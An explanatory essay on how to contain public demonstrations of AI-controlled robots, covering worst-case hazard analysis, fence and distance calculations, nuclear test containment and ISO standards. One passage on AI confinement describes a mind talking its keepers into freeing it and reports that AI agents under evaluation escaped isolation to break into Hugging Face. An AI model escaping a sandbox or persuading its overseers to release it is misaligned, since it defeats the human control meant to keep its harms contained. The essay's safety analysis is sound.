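# Containing a demonstration of an autonomous system: what laboratory shielding and simulation can and cannot assure

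## What it means to contain an autonomous system for a demonstration

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions from what it senses, without a person commanding each one. Containing it means keeping any harm it could do within a known space for a known time. The need arises when a developer wants to show the machine to people who did not build it, and when it has actuators, which are parts that act on the physical world, such as motors, valves, grippers and heaters. Engineers who test jet engines and rockets face much the same problem, as do biologists who work with dangerous germs.

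*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that a perception model can be harmless on its own but hazardous once it is connected to actuators, because physical motion can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it. A program that mistakes a child for a coat stand returns a wrong label, but if it also controls a robot's leg, the robot may kick the child. The survey distinguishes robotics in general from "embodied AI", in which a learned system perceives, decides and acts in a continuous loop. Many robots at public shows are not embodied AI in this sense, because a person steers them or they replay a fixed routine.

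### Between a test and a deployment

In a private test, everyone in the room knows the machine, they can stop whenever they like, and a fall is a useful result. A demonstration adds visitors who do not know where to stand, a starting time, and a wish to impress, which favours fast, showy movement and a clear view. A deployed machine works for months in places its makers did not arrange, often with nobody watching, whereas a demonstration lasts minutes, in one room, with staff present. The developer therefore has a much smaller claim to defend than a manufacturer, and can check it more thoroughly.

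A test can become a demonstration without the people running it noticing. On 12 November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, central China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a visit with her kindergarten class. She lost four teeth, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei* (2026). A staff member was steering the robot by remote control and, the museum said, misjudged the safe distance. Local officials cited in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (羊城晚报, Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) said the staff were still adjusting and rehearsing an act that had not yet opened to the public. Although the staff were rehearsing, the act carried the risks of a public show because the children were within reach of the robot's leg.

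*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), describes two more cases. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator. In Urumqi that June, a robot performing martial arts hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick. Neither site had a rigid barrier. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the Urumqi case with its exact cause still unknown. These accidents are poor evidence about how learned controllers fail, because a person was steering the robot in Xiangyang and the reports don't make clear how the other two were controlled. They are better evidence about distance, because in all three cases spectators stood where the robot could reach them, and a solid fence would have helped whatever the cause.

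Outside rules give a developer limited help. A manager at a Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that the trade has no common standard, so operators do not know what would count as compliance. He said the usual practice is a stage, or a rope and an attendant, all voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). It lets exhibitors show a non-compliant machine if a visible sign makes that clear. It also requires "adequate measures" to protect people during demonstrations, but gives no figure for what is adequate. The regulation does not cover machines specially designed and built for research for temporary use in laboratories. A laboratory that shows its own prototype may therefore have no certificate to cite, and has to make the safety argument itself.

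### The terms

Shielding is a barrier against one specific thing. The metal mesh in a microwave oven's door, for example, keeps microwaves in but lets light out, and it doesn't stop the smell of burnt food from escaping.

Physical containment, the wider term, means keeping harmful energy, objects, materials or signals inside a space by walls, distance, restraints or seals. Chaining a dog in the middle of a large yard uses restraint and distance to keep it from biting the neighbours, but does not contain the sound of its barking.

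The design basis of a barrier is the set of events its builders made and tested it to withstand. If a seven-metre wave comes over a sea wall built for five-metre waves, the builders may have done nothing wrong, because that wave was outside the design basis. No one can say whether a barrier will hold without first specifying the event. For an autonomous machine, the event to specify is the worst credible behaviour, meaning the most harmful thing the hardware could physically do, regardless of what anyone expects the software to do.

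Validation means checking a model against measurements of the real thing, for a stated use. Checking a formula for a car's braking distance on dry asphalt validates it for dry asphalt, but a driver on ice should not rely on it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Even with a good guard and a trained operator, a table saw occasionally cuts off a finger, and someone has to decide whether to accept that risk.

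The European Union regulation also defines a danger zone as any zone in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk, and an exposed person as anyone "wholly or partially" inside it. A visitor who pushes a phone through the fence to take a picture is an exposed person if the machine can reach the visitor's hand.

### The usual order of safety measures

Safety engineers rank protective measures, and the regulation makes the ranking binding on manufacturers:

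1. Remove the hazard, or reduce it through the design of the machine.
2. Guard against what design cannot remove.
3. Tell users about the risks that remain, and specify any training or protective equipment they need.

For a walking robot, using weaker motors is a design measure, a fence is a guard, and a briefing for visitors is information. The category of a speed limit depends on how it is imposed. If the motors cannot turn any faster, the limit is part of the design. A limit that exists only as a software setting deserves much less trust, because the learned controller or a hurried operator might change it.

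ISO (2003), the international standards body, put design first because the effects of design are likely to last, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may ignore instructions. The draft revision of the same family of standards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), still covers design, safeguarding and instructions.

Shielding belongs to the second step. Simulation is not on the list because a simulated run does not remove a hazard or protect anyone from it. Simulation can help a developer find a hazard or estimate how often the machine will misbehave, but any protection has to come from the changes the developer then makes.

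### Where the idea of confining an AI comes from

The idea of confining an AI comes from computer security, where engineers run software they do not trust in a "sandbox", an isolated system with few ways in or out. Writers on advanced AI soon doubted that this would work. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was intrinsically impractical because a mind that thought far faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes controlling what an AI can do from shaping what it wants, and recommends confinement only as a supplement to the second. One reason is that a more capable system finds more of the flaws in its box, including the people who read its output and might do it a favour. Another is that every channel the keepers close makes the system less useful. Isolation has already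 failed against present-day software. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in supposed isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation group METR reported that August. A steel fence is harder to outwit than a sandbox, though a person can still be talked into opening its gate. Machine designers have likewise learned from more ordinary experience to make a machine safe in itself before putting a barrier round it.

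### An invented example

The robot, the room and the figures in this example are invented. A developer plans to show a walking robot that weighs 35 kg, stands 1.3 m tall and has a top speed of 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. A learned model controls the robot, so its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The robot will walk about for 20 minutes in a 6 m by 6 m bay, behind a fence 2 m high. The bay is inside a radio-shielded room, where 40 visitors will stand outside the fence.

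The robot has completed 3,000 runs in a simulator and 30 on the real hardware, all of them clean. The developer counts a run as clean if the robot finishes its routine without falling, touching the fence or needing a stop. A run in which the robot charged at the fence and turned away just short of it would therefore count as clean. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify claims about AI-controlled machines, warns about this kind of score because it mixes safe successes with those achieved through unsafe behaviour.

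### The claim and its premises

Asked whether the event is safe, the developer answers: "It is safe, because the laboratory is shielded and the simulations went well." The answer gives two reasons, and they work differently. If the shielding does what the developer hopes, the robot's behaviour does not matter to anyone outside, since all the harm stays in. The simulations are there to show that the robot will behave. Written out, the answer depends on four premises:

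- The barrier stops everything harmful that the robot can send out.
- The barrier stays in the state the developer assumed, for the whole event.
- The simulated runs resemble the real one in everything that bears on harm.
- The barrier and the simulation do not share an error.

Even if the room's shielding blocks every radio signal, the robot can still fall against the fence, throw off a broken part at speed, or have a battery fire. "Shielded" describes only the room's effect on radio waves, but the developer used it as if it covered every hazard.

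A barrier also has to stay as it was when it was tested. Staff may prop the door open for latecomers, or a photographer may ask for a fence panel to be removed. The European Union regulation requires that guards be securely held in place and hard to bypass, which suggests that people often try to bypass them. Visitors also have to stay where the test assumed they would be, because a fence that protects people standing a metre back may not protect people leaning on it.

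*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that simulation is limited by the fidelity of the model and the truth of its assumptions, and physical testing by the situations it covers and the time it lasts. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the simulation-to-reality gap. If the developer's simulator contained an empty room, none of the 3,000 runs included 40 people moving, talking and taking photographs. The robot acts on what it senses, so the audience is part of its input, and another 3,000 runs in the same empty room would not test how it responds to them. The survey also ties every claim to a particular configuration of machine, task and surroundings, so after a new foot or a software update the night before, it is again uncertain whether the claims hold.

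Shared errors are the easiest of these to miss, because two safeguards look much better than one. The chance of harm to someone outside is the chance that the robot misbehaves dangerously, multiplied by the chance that the barrier fails *given that misbehaviour*. If each is 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 10,000. But suppose the developer took a top speed of 2 m/s from a data sheet and used it both to choose the fence and to set up the simulator. If the real robot can reach 3 m/s, it carries 2.25 times the energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. No simulated run would have shown such an impact, and the developer didn't choose the fence to withstand one. If the robot hits the fence at that speed, the fence's chance of failing may be close to 1, which would put the combined risk nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000.

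The barrier is the stronger of the two reasons. If the developer could prove that it would hold against the worst credible behaviour and stay in place, people outside would be protected even if every simulation were worthless. Good simulations cannot make up for a missing barrier, because they support only a forecast of what the robot will do. Proof is rarely available for either, so a careful developer writes a safety case, an argument that sets out each premise with the evidence for it.

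Even a perfect barrier does not protect people who are on the same side of it as the robot. In the example, the radio-shielded room encloses both the visitors and the robot, so the shielding does not protect the visitors from a kick. The fence separates them from the robot, but the developer's answer leaves it out. The fence also stops protecting anyone who enters the bay, such as a technician restarting the robot or a guest shaking its hand. That person's safety then depends on how hard the robot can hit, what it does next, and how quickly someone can stop it.

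## Working out the worst the machine could do

How hard a robot can hit depends on its motors, its weight and whatever it can pick up. A developer can measure these without predicting what the software will do. Together they determine the worst credible behaviour, which the barrier has to stop.

### Starting from the hardware

The developer finds the largest physically possible value for each way the machine can store or deliver energy. The invented robot also has two arms with grippers, which its routine never uses, and a 500 watt-hour battery.

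| Property | What the developer needs to know | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and speed | The fastest the whole body can move, from a measurement | 35 kg at 2 m/s |
| Height | How far its weight can drop, and where it can land | Centre of mass 0.7 m up, total height 1.3 m |
| Reach | Every point a hand or foot can get to, including gaps in the fence | Arms 0.5 m long |
| Limb speed | The fastest a hand or foot can move | Hand at 8 m/s |
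| Grip | The heaviest object it can hold, and how hard it squeezes | 0.5 kg |
| Stored energy | Batteries, springs, compressed gas, raised weights | 500 watt-hours |
| Heat | The hottest surface, and what could catch fire | Motors and battery |
| Materials within reach | Anything it could throw, spill, break or ignite | A water bottle someone left behind |

At full speed the robot's kinetic energy is ½ × 35 × 2² = 70 joules (J), about the same as a 7 kg bowling ball after a one-metre drop. Falling over releases more energy, even from a standstill. If the centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 206 J. The battery holds 1.8 million joules, more than 25,000 times the robot's kinetic energy at full speed. In a fire the battery would release that energy as heat, along with smoke, and a fence would not stop either.

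"Credible" here means physically possible for this machine in this room. Any movement the robot's joints and motors allow belongs on the list, even if nobody can think of a reason the software would command it.

A fence is needed in case the robot departs from its routine, but developers often prefer to start from what they expect the machine to do. If the routine calls for a walk at 1 m/s, the robot has only 17.5 J of kinetic energy, and a fence that can withstand 17.5 J is cheaper. That fence is only sure to hold while the robot keeps to its routine. The worst case also matters for a machine under human control. At the museum in Xiangyang, staff who had measured how far the robot's leg could reach would have known where children must not stand, whoever was steering.

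### Burying a bomb for its largest yield

*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American weapons engineers set the burial depth of each underground nuclear test by the device's maximum credible yield, the most energy they thought it could physically release. This was often much larger than the design yield, the energy they meant it to release.

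They arrived at their rule for the depth by way of a failure. In September 1957 they fired Rainier, the first test meant to stay entirely underground, inside a mesa in Nevada. It released 1.7 kilotons and no radioactive material escaped. From Rainier they derived a formula:

Depth in feet = 300 × cube root of the yield in kilotons

The cube root appears because an explosion with eight times the energy crushes roughly eight times the volume of rock, and a sphere with eight times the volume is only twice as wide.

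For Rainier's yield, the formula gives about 360 feet, but the actual test was much deeper. In the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Caging the Dragon* (1995), a book of interviews with containment scientists, Gary Higgins recalled that the crew who later drilled down to it began 860 feet above. The next few tests were also deeper than the formula required, because tunnelling was more convenient lower in the mesa, so they did not test whether the formula's depth was enough. The engineers first fired a test at exactly that depth on 30 October 1958, and the test, called Blanca, vented radioactive material at the surface.

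Higgins said he and his colleagues went through those early series "without really understanding anything about containment". Rainier's builders had curved its tunnel into a spiral, expecting the shock wave to squeeze it shut before the debris got around the curve. The tunnel held the debris, but Higgins thought it did so "for all the wrong reasons".

After Blanca, the engineers added a few hundred feet to the formula as a safety factor. The later rule set the depth in feet at 400 times the cube root of the yield, with a minimum of 600 feet. They chose the minimum after a statistical study of radioactive seeps found that explosions at 600 feet or deeper were about half as likely to cause a seep as those at less than 500 feet, even when the depths were equivalent under the cube-root rule.

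For an 8-kiloton device the cube root is 2, so the first rule gives 600 feet and the later one 800. If 8 kilotons is only the design yield and the device could release 27, the cube root is 3 and the later rule requires 1,200 feet. Even with the later rule, an engineer who used the design yield would bury the device 400 feet too shallow. Containment also depended on more than depth. The Baneberry test vented in 1970, probably because of the local geology, and led to a stronger review panel.

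### Castle Bravo and its upper limit

A rule based on the maximum depends on estimating that maximum correctly. The usual example of a wrong estimate is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb released 15 megatons. The prediction was five megatons according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, and six according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). The lithium in the fuel was 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. The model used to predict the yield left out the reactions of lithium-7, which added greatly to the explosion. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the blast also affected ships outside the danger zone, which planners had computed from the mistaken prediction.

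Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in the official history *Castle Bravo*, disagree about the zone. They accept that the yield was far above the best estimate, but cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the bomb's designers gave the test's scientific leaders an upper limit high enough to cover 15 megatons. The designers did not expect the yield to reach that limit, but said that safety planning should allow for it. The policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft at distances based on his own, still higher limit, and this may have saved lives. The official Danger Area, a rectangle of about 335 by 150 miles, existed to keep foreign observers away and was not calculated from the yield.

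Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they were not neutral. Still, the message was sent eleven days before the explosion, which makes it better evidence than a later account.

Fallout nevertheless reached inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the design yield, because the smaller explosion would also have sent an enormous cloud into the stratosphere. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of about the same size. In their view, the forecasters' mistake was underestimating how much radioactive material would fall from that height.

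An earlier success had encouraged that mistake. Before a 10-megaton test called Mike in 1952, planners had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. They tried to avoid evacuating anyone for the 1954 series, partly because Mike had left surprisingly little measurable contamination and partly to save money.

If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, a larger safety factor on the yield would not have protected the islanders. The planners had a sound upper limit for the energy of the explosion, but they did not treat the fallout with the same caution. A developer can make the same mistake with the robot by calculating its energy as 70 J and choosing a fence that can withstand that impact, but not considering what might go over the fence.

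### A bottle over the fence

Suppose someone leaves a half-litre bottle of water in the bay. It weighs 0.5 kg, and the robot can pick it up. The developer has run all the arm's joints at full speed with that weight in the gripper, and the hand reached 8 m/s. The robot stands in the middle of the bay, 3 m from the fence, and releases the bottle 1.2 m above the floor at an upward angle of 45 degrees.

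At that angle the bottle starts with equal forward and upward speeds of 8 × 0.707, or 5.66 m/s. It reaches the fence after 3 ÷ 5.66 = 0.53 seconds. Without gravity it would have risen 3 m by then, but gravity reduces the rise by ½ × 9.81 × 0.53², or about 1.4 m. Its height at the fence is therefore:

1.2 + 3.0 − 1.4 = 2.8 m

The fence is 2 m high, so the bottle clears it by 0.8 m. It lands after 1.34 seconds, about 7.6 m from the robot and 4.6 m beyond the fence, possibly among the visitors. The bottle leaves the hand with only 16 J, less than a quarter of the energy of the charging robot, but a stronger fence would not stop it because it passes over the top.

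A different angle or position can send the bottle higher at the fence or farther past it. At 65 degrees the bottle crosses the fence line at 3.8 m, though it lands closer, about 5.5 m from the robot. If the robot first walks to within 1 m of the fence, the 45-degree throw just clears the top and lands about 6.6 m beyond the fence. The developer must therefore find the greatest height and the greatest distance separately. The height determines how tall the barrier must be, and the distance determines where visitors can stand if the barrier is lower than that. These figures ignore air resistance, which makes little difference to a full bottle over a few metres.

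### Finding the unsafe commands

The bottle leaves the bay only if the gripper opens during the swing. Opening the gripper is harmless at most other times, so the hardware list alone does not show when it is dangerous. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding when such actions are dangerous. Engineers have used it in fields such as aviation, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI. STPA treats harm as the result of inadequate control, so it can find accidents in which every part works as designed.

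The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, such as an injured visitor, and the hazards that could cause them, such as an object flying out of the bay. The analyst then draws a diagram of who commands what. In the example, the operator commands the learned controller and the controller commands the motors, while sensors and the operator's eyes supply feedback. Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn in the *STPA Handbook* that an arrow on this diagram shows only that a command can be sent, not that it will be carried out.

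The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas define one as a command that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". They illustrate the four types with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The command is missing: the system does not brake after landing.
- Giving the command is itself dangerous: the system brakes during a normal take-off.
- The command comes at the wrong time: the system brakes too late after touchdown.
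- The command lasts for the wrong time: the system releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed down enough.

A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. Three entries for the robot might look like this:

| Controller | Error | Command | Situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Gives the command | Walk forward at full speed | The robot is facing the fence, less than 1 m away | The robot strikes the fence |
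| Learned controller | Gives it too early | Open the gripper | The arm is still swinging upwards with an object in the hand | The object flies out of the bay |
| Operator | Keeps it on too long | Close the gripper | A guest is shaking the robot's hand | The gripper crushes the guest's fingers |

The table should record the robot's actual situation, such as "the robot is less than 1 m from the fence." An error in the robot's estimate of that distance is a possible cause of the command, and the last stage of STPA collects such causes. For a command to charge at the fence, they might include a sensor that misses the mesh and reports open floor beyond it.

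The developer has to include an entry even if a safeguard already covers it. The robot's charge at the fence must be recorded because the fence might fail, and because nobody wants the robot to charge at it anyway. Leveson and Thomas also say that engineers should ideally start the analysis before they choose any safeguards, so that the entries can shape the design.

The handbook describes the four types as "provably complete", but that claim covers only the categories. A table can still have gaps, because someone has to think of each situation. This is harder with a learned controller, which may send its motors hundreds of small adjustments a second, none of them labelled "throw". The handbook advises starting with broad actions and adding detail later, so an analyst can write "swing the arm" and "open the gripper" before studying individual motor signals. Berger's *STPA Guide* works through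 the method with an autonomous work machine, which is a closer model for the robot than an aircraft's brakes.

The control diagram also tends to leave out purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire might spread. An analyst who looked only at commands could miss the risk of a battery catching fire while the robot is idle. The hardware list would include the battery whatever the robot was doing.

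### Limiting the hardware

A developer might object that this worst-case analysis makes every demonstration impossible. Almost any machine looks dangerous if one assumes the worst of every part, and few laboratories will build a fence nearly 4 m high for a 20-minute demonstration.

The objection has some force, but the planners of Castle Bravo partly answered it by using the maximum yield when planning to protect people and the most probable yield when planning to protect equipment. The developer can do the same, protecting the visitors from the robot's fastest throw while accepting that the robot may break a camera inside the bay.

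The better answer is to change the machine. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* reports that nuclear engineers found about one drill hole in 25 unsuitable for its planned test, but could usually keep the hole for a test with a smaller explosion.

The same approach works for the bottle. If released at 1.2 m, it must rise less than 0.8 m to stay below the top of a 2 m fence. An object thrown straight up at speed *v* rises *v*² ÷ (2 × 9.81) metres, so the bottle's speed must stay below √(2 × 9.81 × 0.8), or about 4 m/s. If the developer halves the hand's top speed to just under 4 m/s, no throw from that height can clear the fence at any angle. If the robot can also let go at 1.5 m, the limit falls to about 3.1 m/s.

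The developer can limit other things too:

- **Walking speed.** Halving it to 1 m/s cuts the energy of a charge from 70 J to 17.5 J.
- **Torque.** Weaker gripper motors cannot squeeze a hand as hard.
- **Payload.** Taking off the grippers and clearing the bay removes the bottle throw. A loose cover on the arm could still fly off, so the speed limit remains useful.
- **Battery.** If the robot uses 300 watts, a 20-minute show needs 100 watt-hours, a fifth of what the battery holds. A smaller battery would have less energy to release in a fire.

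The limit has to hold no matter what the software commands. Lowering the supply voltage reduces a motor's top speed, limiting the current reduces its torque, and a steel stop can keep a joint from turning too far. After making such a change, the developer should command full speed and repeat the measurements on the arm.

Limits can also create new problems. A walking robot recovers from a stumble with quick, forceful steps, so weaker legs may make it fall more often, and a fall already releases about 206 J. The developer would probably do better to slow the arms, leave the legs as they are, and plan for a fall against the fence. This would require new runs, because all the earlier ones used the faster arms.

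Sometimes the dangerous ability is what the audience has come to see. If the demonstration is meant to show an 8 m/s throw, the developer cannot slow the arm to 4 m/s. The developer must either pay for a barrier that can contain the throw or have the visitors watch by video from another room.

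## Building and testing the physical barrier

No single barrier stops every hazard listed for the hypothetical robot, so the developer has to check each barrier against each hazard and will usually need more than one barrier.

| Barrier | What it stops | What gets past it | What it costs the show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Anything that runs out of reach or energy before it gets to the visitors | A longer throw than the developer allowed for | A large room, and a poor view of small movements |
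| Mesh fence | The robot's body, and objects larger than the holes | Objects over the top, small fragments, fingers, smoke | A slightly broken view |
| Solid clear screen | The body, fragments, splashes and reaching hands | Objects over the top, smoke | Glare, muffled sound and heavier posts |
| Tether from above | Falls, and walking beyond the rope's length | Thrown objects, fire | A smaller routine, and doubt about whether the robot balances by itself |
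| Mechanical stops | Joint movement past a set angle | Everything the robot can do within that angle | Some of the robot's movements |
| Closed cell with a roof | Throws in any direction, and smoke if the cell is sealed and has its own extraction | Noise, and some heat | A view through a window or by video, and slow access for staff |

Distance is an inexpensive safeguard if the room is large enough, but it works only while people keep to it, and tape on the floor is a weak way to hold them back. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, describes virtual reality experiments in which people did assembly work beside a robot. Some stayed well clear of the zone in which a sensor would stop the robot. Others took the shortest route and accepted setting off the sensor if doing so added little work. Floor markings alone were sometimes not enough, but markings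 combined with a warning area worked well. These results may not apply to visitors, but visitors know less about the machine than workers do and have more reason to move close to it, for example to take a photograph.

For the example, a mesh fence is a sensible starting point. It contains the robot's body, and the slower arms described earlier can't throw a bottle over it. If the developer needs to run the arms at full speed, the bay needs a roof. Either way, a battery fire requires separate precautions, such as smoke extraction and a clear exit for visitors.

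### What the robot-cell standards cover

Factories have kept robot arms behind fences for decades. The main standard for doing so is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is for the company that makes the robot. It sets requirements for four ways of limiting motion:

- Mechanical limits, such as a steel block that a joint cannot pass.
- Electro-mechanical limits, such as a switch that cuts the power when a joint reaches it.
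- Software limits.
- Dynamic limits, which change while the robot works.

It also covers functions that keep the robot's stopping time or stopping distance below a set value.

Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is for whoever builds the cell around the robot. Its requirements follow roughly the order in which a builder would work:

1. Assess the risks of the whole application, including the tools and the objects that the robot handles.
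2. Lay out the cell, limit how far the robot can move, and make sure that nobody can become trapped inside.
3. Protect the perimeter with guards or sensors, at the necessary minimum distances.
4. Provide emergency and protective stops, and prevent the robot from restarting unexpectedly.
5. Verify and validate the guards, the protective devices and the settings of the safety functions.

The first step matters because the same robot can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. ISO contrasts a robot that carries a hot metal bolt with one that carries a box of paper tissues. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because a builder can validate only a particular application as safe for working beside people. A sales brochure that calls a robot safe around people is therefore not evidence that a particular demonstration is safe.

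The developer can use these steps as a checklist but cannot claim to comply with the standard, which excludes applications to which the public has access. The standard covers workplaces, such as laboratories, where nobody expects the public to be present. The bay might therefore qualify on an ordinary working day, but the arrival of 40 visitors would put it outside the standard's scope.

### The distance for a person coming in

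Where a cell has a sensor or a gate in place of a fixed fence, a person can get in while the robot is still moving. ISO 13855 gives the distance at which to place such a safeguard so that the machine stops before the person reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a company that sells safety equipment, gives the current formula, from the 2024 edition:

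S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- **S** is the separation distance, the least distance allowed between the safeguard and the danger.
- **K** is the speed at which the person approaches. The standard uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a moving hand or arm.
- **T** is the time from the moment the safeguard reacts until the machine is safe. It includes the delay in the electronics and the time the machine takes to stop. Anyone who measures it should take the longest of ten measurements.
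- **D<sub>DS</sub>** is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. An arm might pass between two light beams, for example.
- **Z** is an extra allowance for things like measurement errors and worn brakes.

DGUV works through an example with a robot arm that stops in 0.3 seconds and a camera system that watches the space around it. The system reliably detects objects 70 mm across, which is too coarse to detect a person's arm, so someone could reach in by 850 mm undetected. A person walking at 1,600 mm per second covers 480 mm while the robot stops. The allowance Z is 120 mm, of which 50 mm is for errors in locating the person and 70 mm is for the size of object the system can detect. The total separation distance is therefore 1,450 mm. A system that detects 55 mm objects would detect the person's arm at the elbow, which reduces the undetected reach to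 388 mm, Z to 105 mm and the total to 973 mm, a saving of almost half a metre.

ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, whose formula for separation distance, S = (K × T) + C, had no separate allowance for measurement errors. A developer who quotes a separation distance should therefore name the edition used to calculate it.

The formula protects a person who moves towards the machine. It gives no distance for a visitor who stands still outside the bay while the machine comes out. ISO also excludes several other situations from the standard:

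- The machine throws something out.
- A mechanical part of the machine fails.
- Something falls under gravity.
- The person runs, jumps or falls towards the machine.
- The person is younger than 14.

This list includes most of the dangers in the robot's hazard table, and its last item would exclude a kindergarten class like the one in Xiangyang.

### The distance for a robot coming out

The developer has to calculate the outward distance separately. Suppose the robot is walking at its top speed of 2 m/s when someone presses the stop button. The electronics take 0.5 seconds to react, and the robot then slows down at 2 m/s².

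- During the delay it covers 2 × 0.5 = 1 m.
- While braking it covers 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 m, which takes one second.

The robot therefore travels 2 m before it stops. It is 1.3 m tall, so if it then falls forwards, its head lands 1.3 m beyond its feet, for a total of 3.3 m. The fence is only 3 m from the middle of the bay, so a robot starting there would hit it. Its feet would stop 1 m short of the fence, and its head would strike the mesh at a height of √(1.3² − 1²), or about 0.83 m, roughly chest height for a five-year-old leaning on the other side.

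In a bay 6 m wide, no spot is more than 3 m from the nearest side, so at 2 m/s a stop button cannot guarantee that the robot stays off the fence, wherever the robot is when someone presses it. The developer has three options. The first is to build a bigger bay. A bay 10 m by 10 m has a central square, 3.4 m on each side, from which the robot can stop and fall without touching anything. The second is to slow the robot down. At 1 m/s it needs only 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.3 = 2.05 m to stop and fall, which leaves a central square 1.9 m on each side in the present bay. But slower legs may make the robot fall more often, as discussed under hardware limits. The third is to accept that the robot will sometimes hit the fence and build the fence to withstand the impact.

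These distances depend on measurements that the developer should make on the demonstration floor. If a smooth floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to brake instead of 1 m, and it would reach the fence before it began to fall.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 does include the movement of the machine in one respect. For a mobile machine it adds a term S<sub>M</sub>, the distance the danger moves while the machine stops. Pilz gives it as:

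S<sub>M</sub> = v₀T − (d/2)t<sub>m</sub>² + (a/2)t<sub>c</sub>²

v₀ is the starting speed, T is again the total stopping time, d is the braking rate, and t<sub>m</sub> is the time spent braking. The last term accounts for a machine that is still speeding up at a rate a during the control system's response time t<sub>c</sub>. The robot is already at top speed, so that term is zero, and the result is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1², or 2 m, as before.

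Light beams around the bay could not replace the fence, because the robot could not stop in time after a person crossed them. A person who walks in at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m in the 1.5 seconds that the robot takes to stop, while the robot covers 2 m. With the allowances from DGUV's example for the coarser sensor, the required separation distance is 2.4 + 0.85 + 0.12 + 2, or about 5.4 m, but the robot is never more than 3 m from the nearest edge. The 5.4 m does not allow for the robot falling over.

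### Why walking robots fit the standards badly

A robot arm bolted to the floor stays where it is when the power goes off, so cutting the power is usually a good way to make it safe. A walking robot keeps its balance only by constantly adjusting its legs, so it falls without power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for automation, called this a new risk that standards must address, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

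Each existing standard leaves out part of the problem. The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides from the standards body ASTM, Prather attributes these gaps to committees having written the standards for static, isolated machines.

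An ISO committee is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need power to stay upright. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, when committee members comment on a draft. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it was still under committee review in September, and the 89 member countries with voting rights had not yet voted on it. Franklin expected publication around May 2028.

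Even the finished standard would not settle how to build the barrier. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, like the one a staff member was steering in Xiangyang. Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate second part on installing such robots for a particular use, and a fence around a bay belongs there. For at least the next few years, a developer who shows a walking robot to visitors will have to work out the barrier from measurements and tests.

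### Southwest Airlines flight 1380

A barrier can pass its test and still fail in use. On 17 April 2018, a Boeing 737 was flying from New York to Dallas with 144 passengers and five crew. As it climbed through about 32,000 feet, one of the 24 fan blades in the left engine broke off at its root, where a fatigue crack had grown.

Engine makers expect a fan blade to break loose occasionally, so they surround the blades with a strong ring called the fan case to catch it. CFM, which made the engine, had demonstrated the case's strength in certification tests by deliberately releasing a blade at the twelve o'clock position, at the top of the engine. On flight 1380, the blade struck the case at six o'clock, at the bottom.

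NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019), a summary by the American accident investigators, sets out what followed:

1. The blade broke up against the case, and the blow sent a wave of deformation through the metal.
2. Some fragments flew forwards into the engine's inlet, at a steeper angle than in the certification tests. Together with the deformation they weakened the inlet, and parts of it came off.
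3. At the bottom of the engine, a fitting connects the case to the fan cowl, the cover around it. The load passed through this fitting into the cowl, a path that the cowl's designers had not taken into account.
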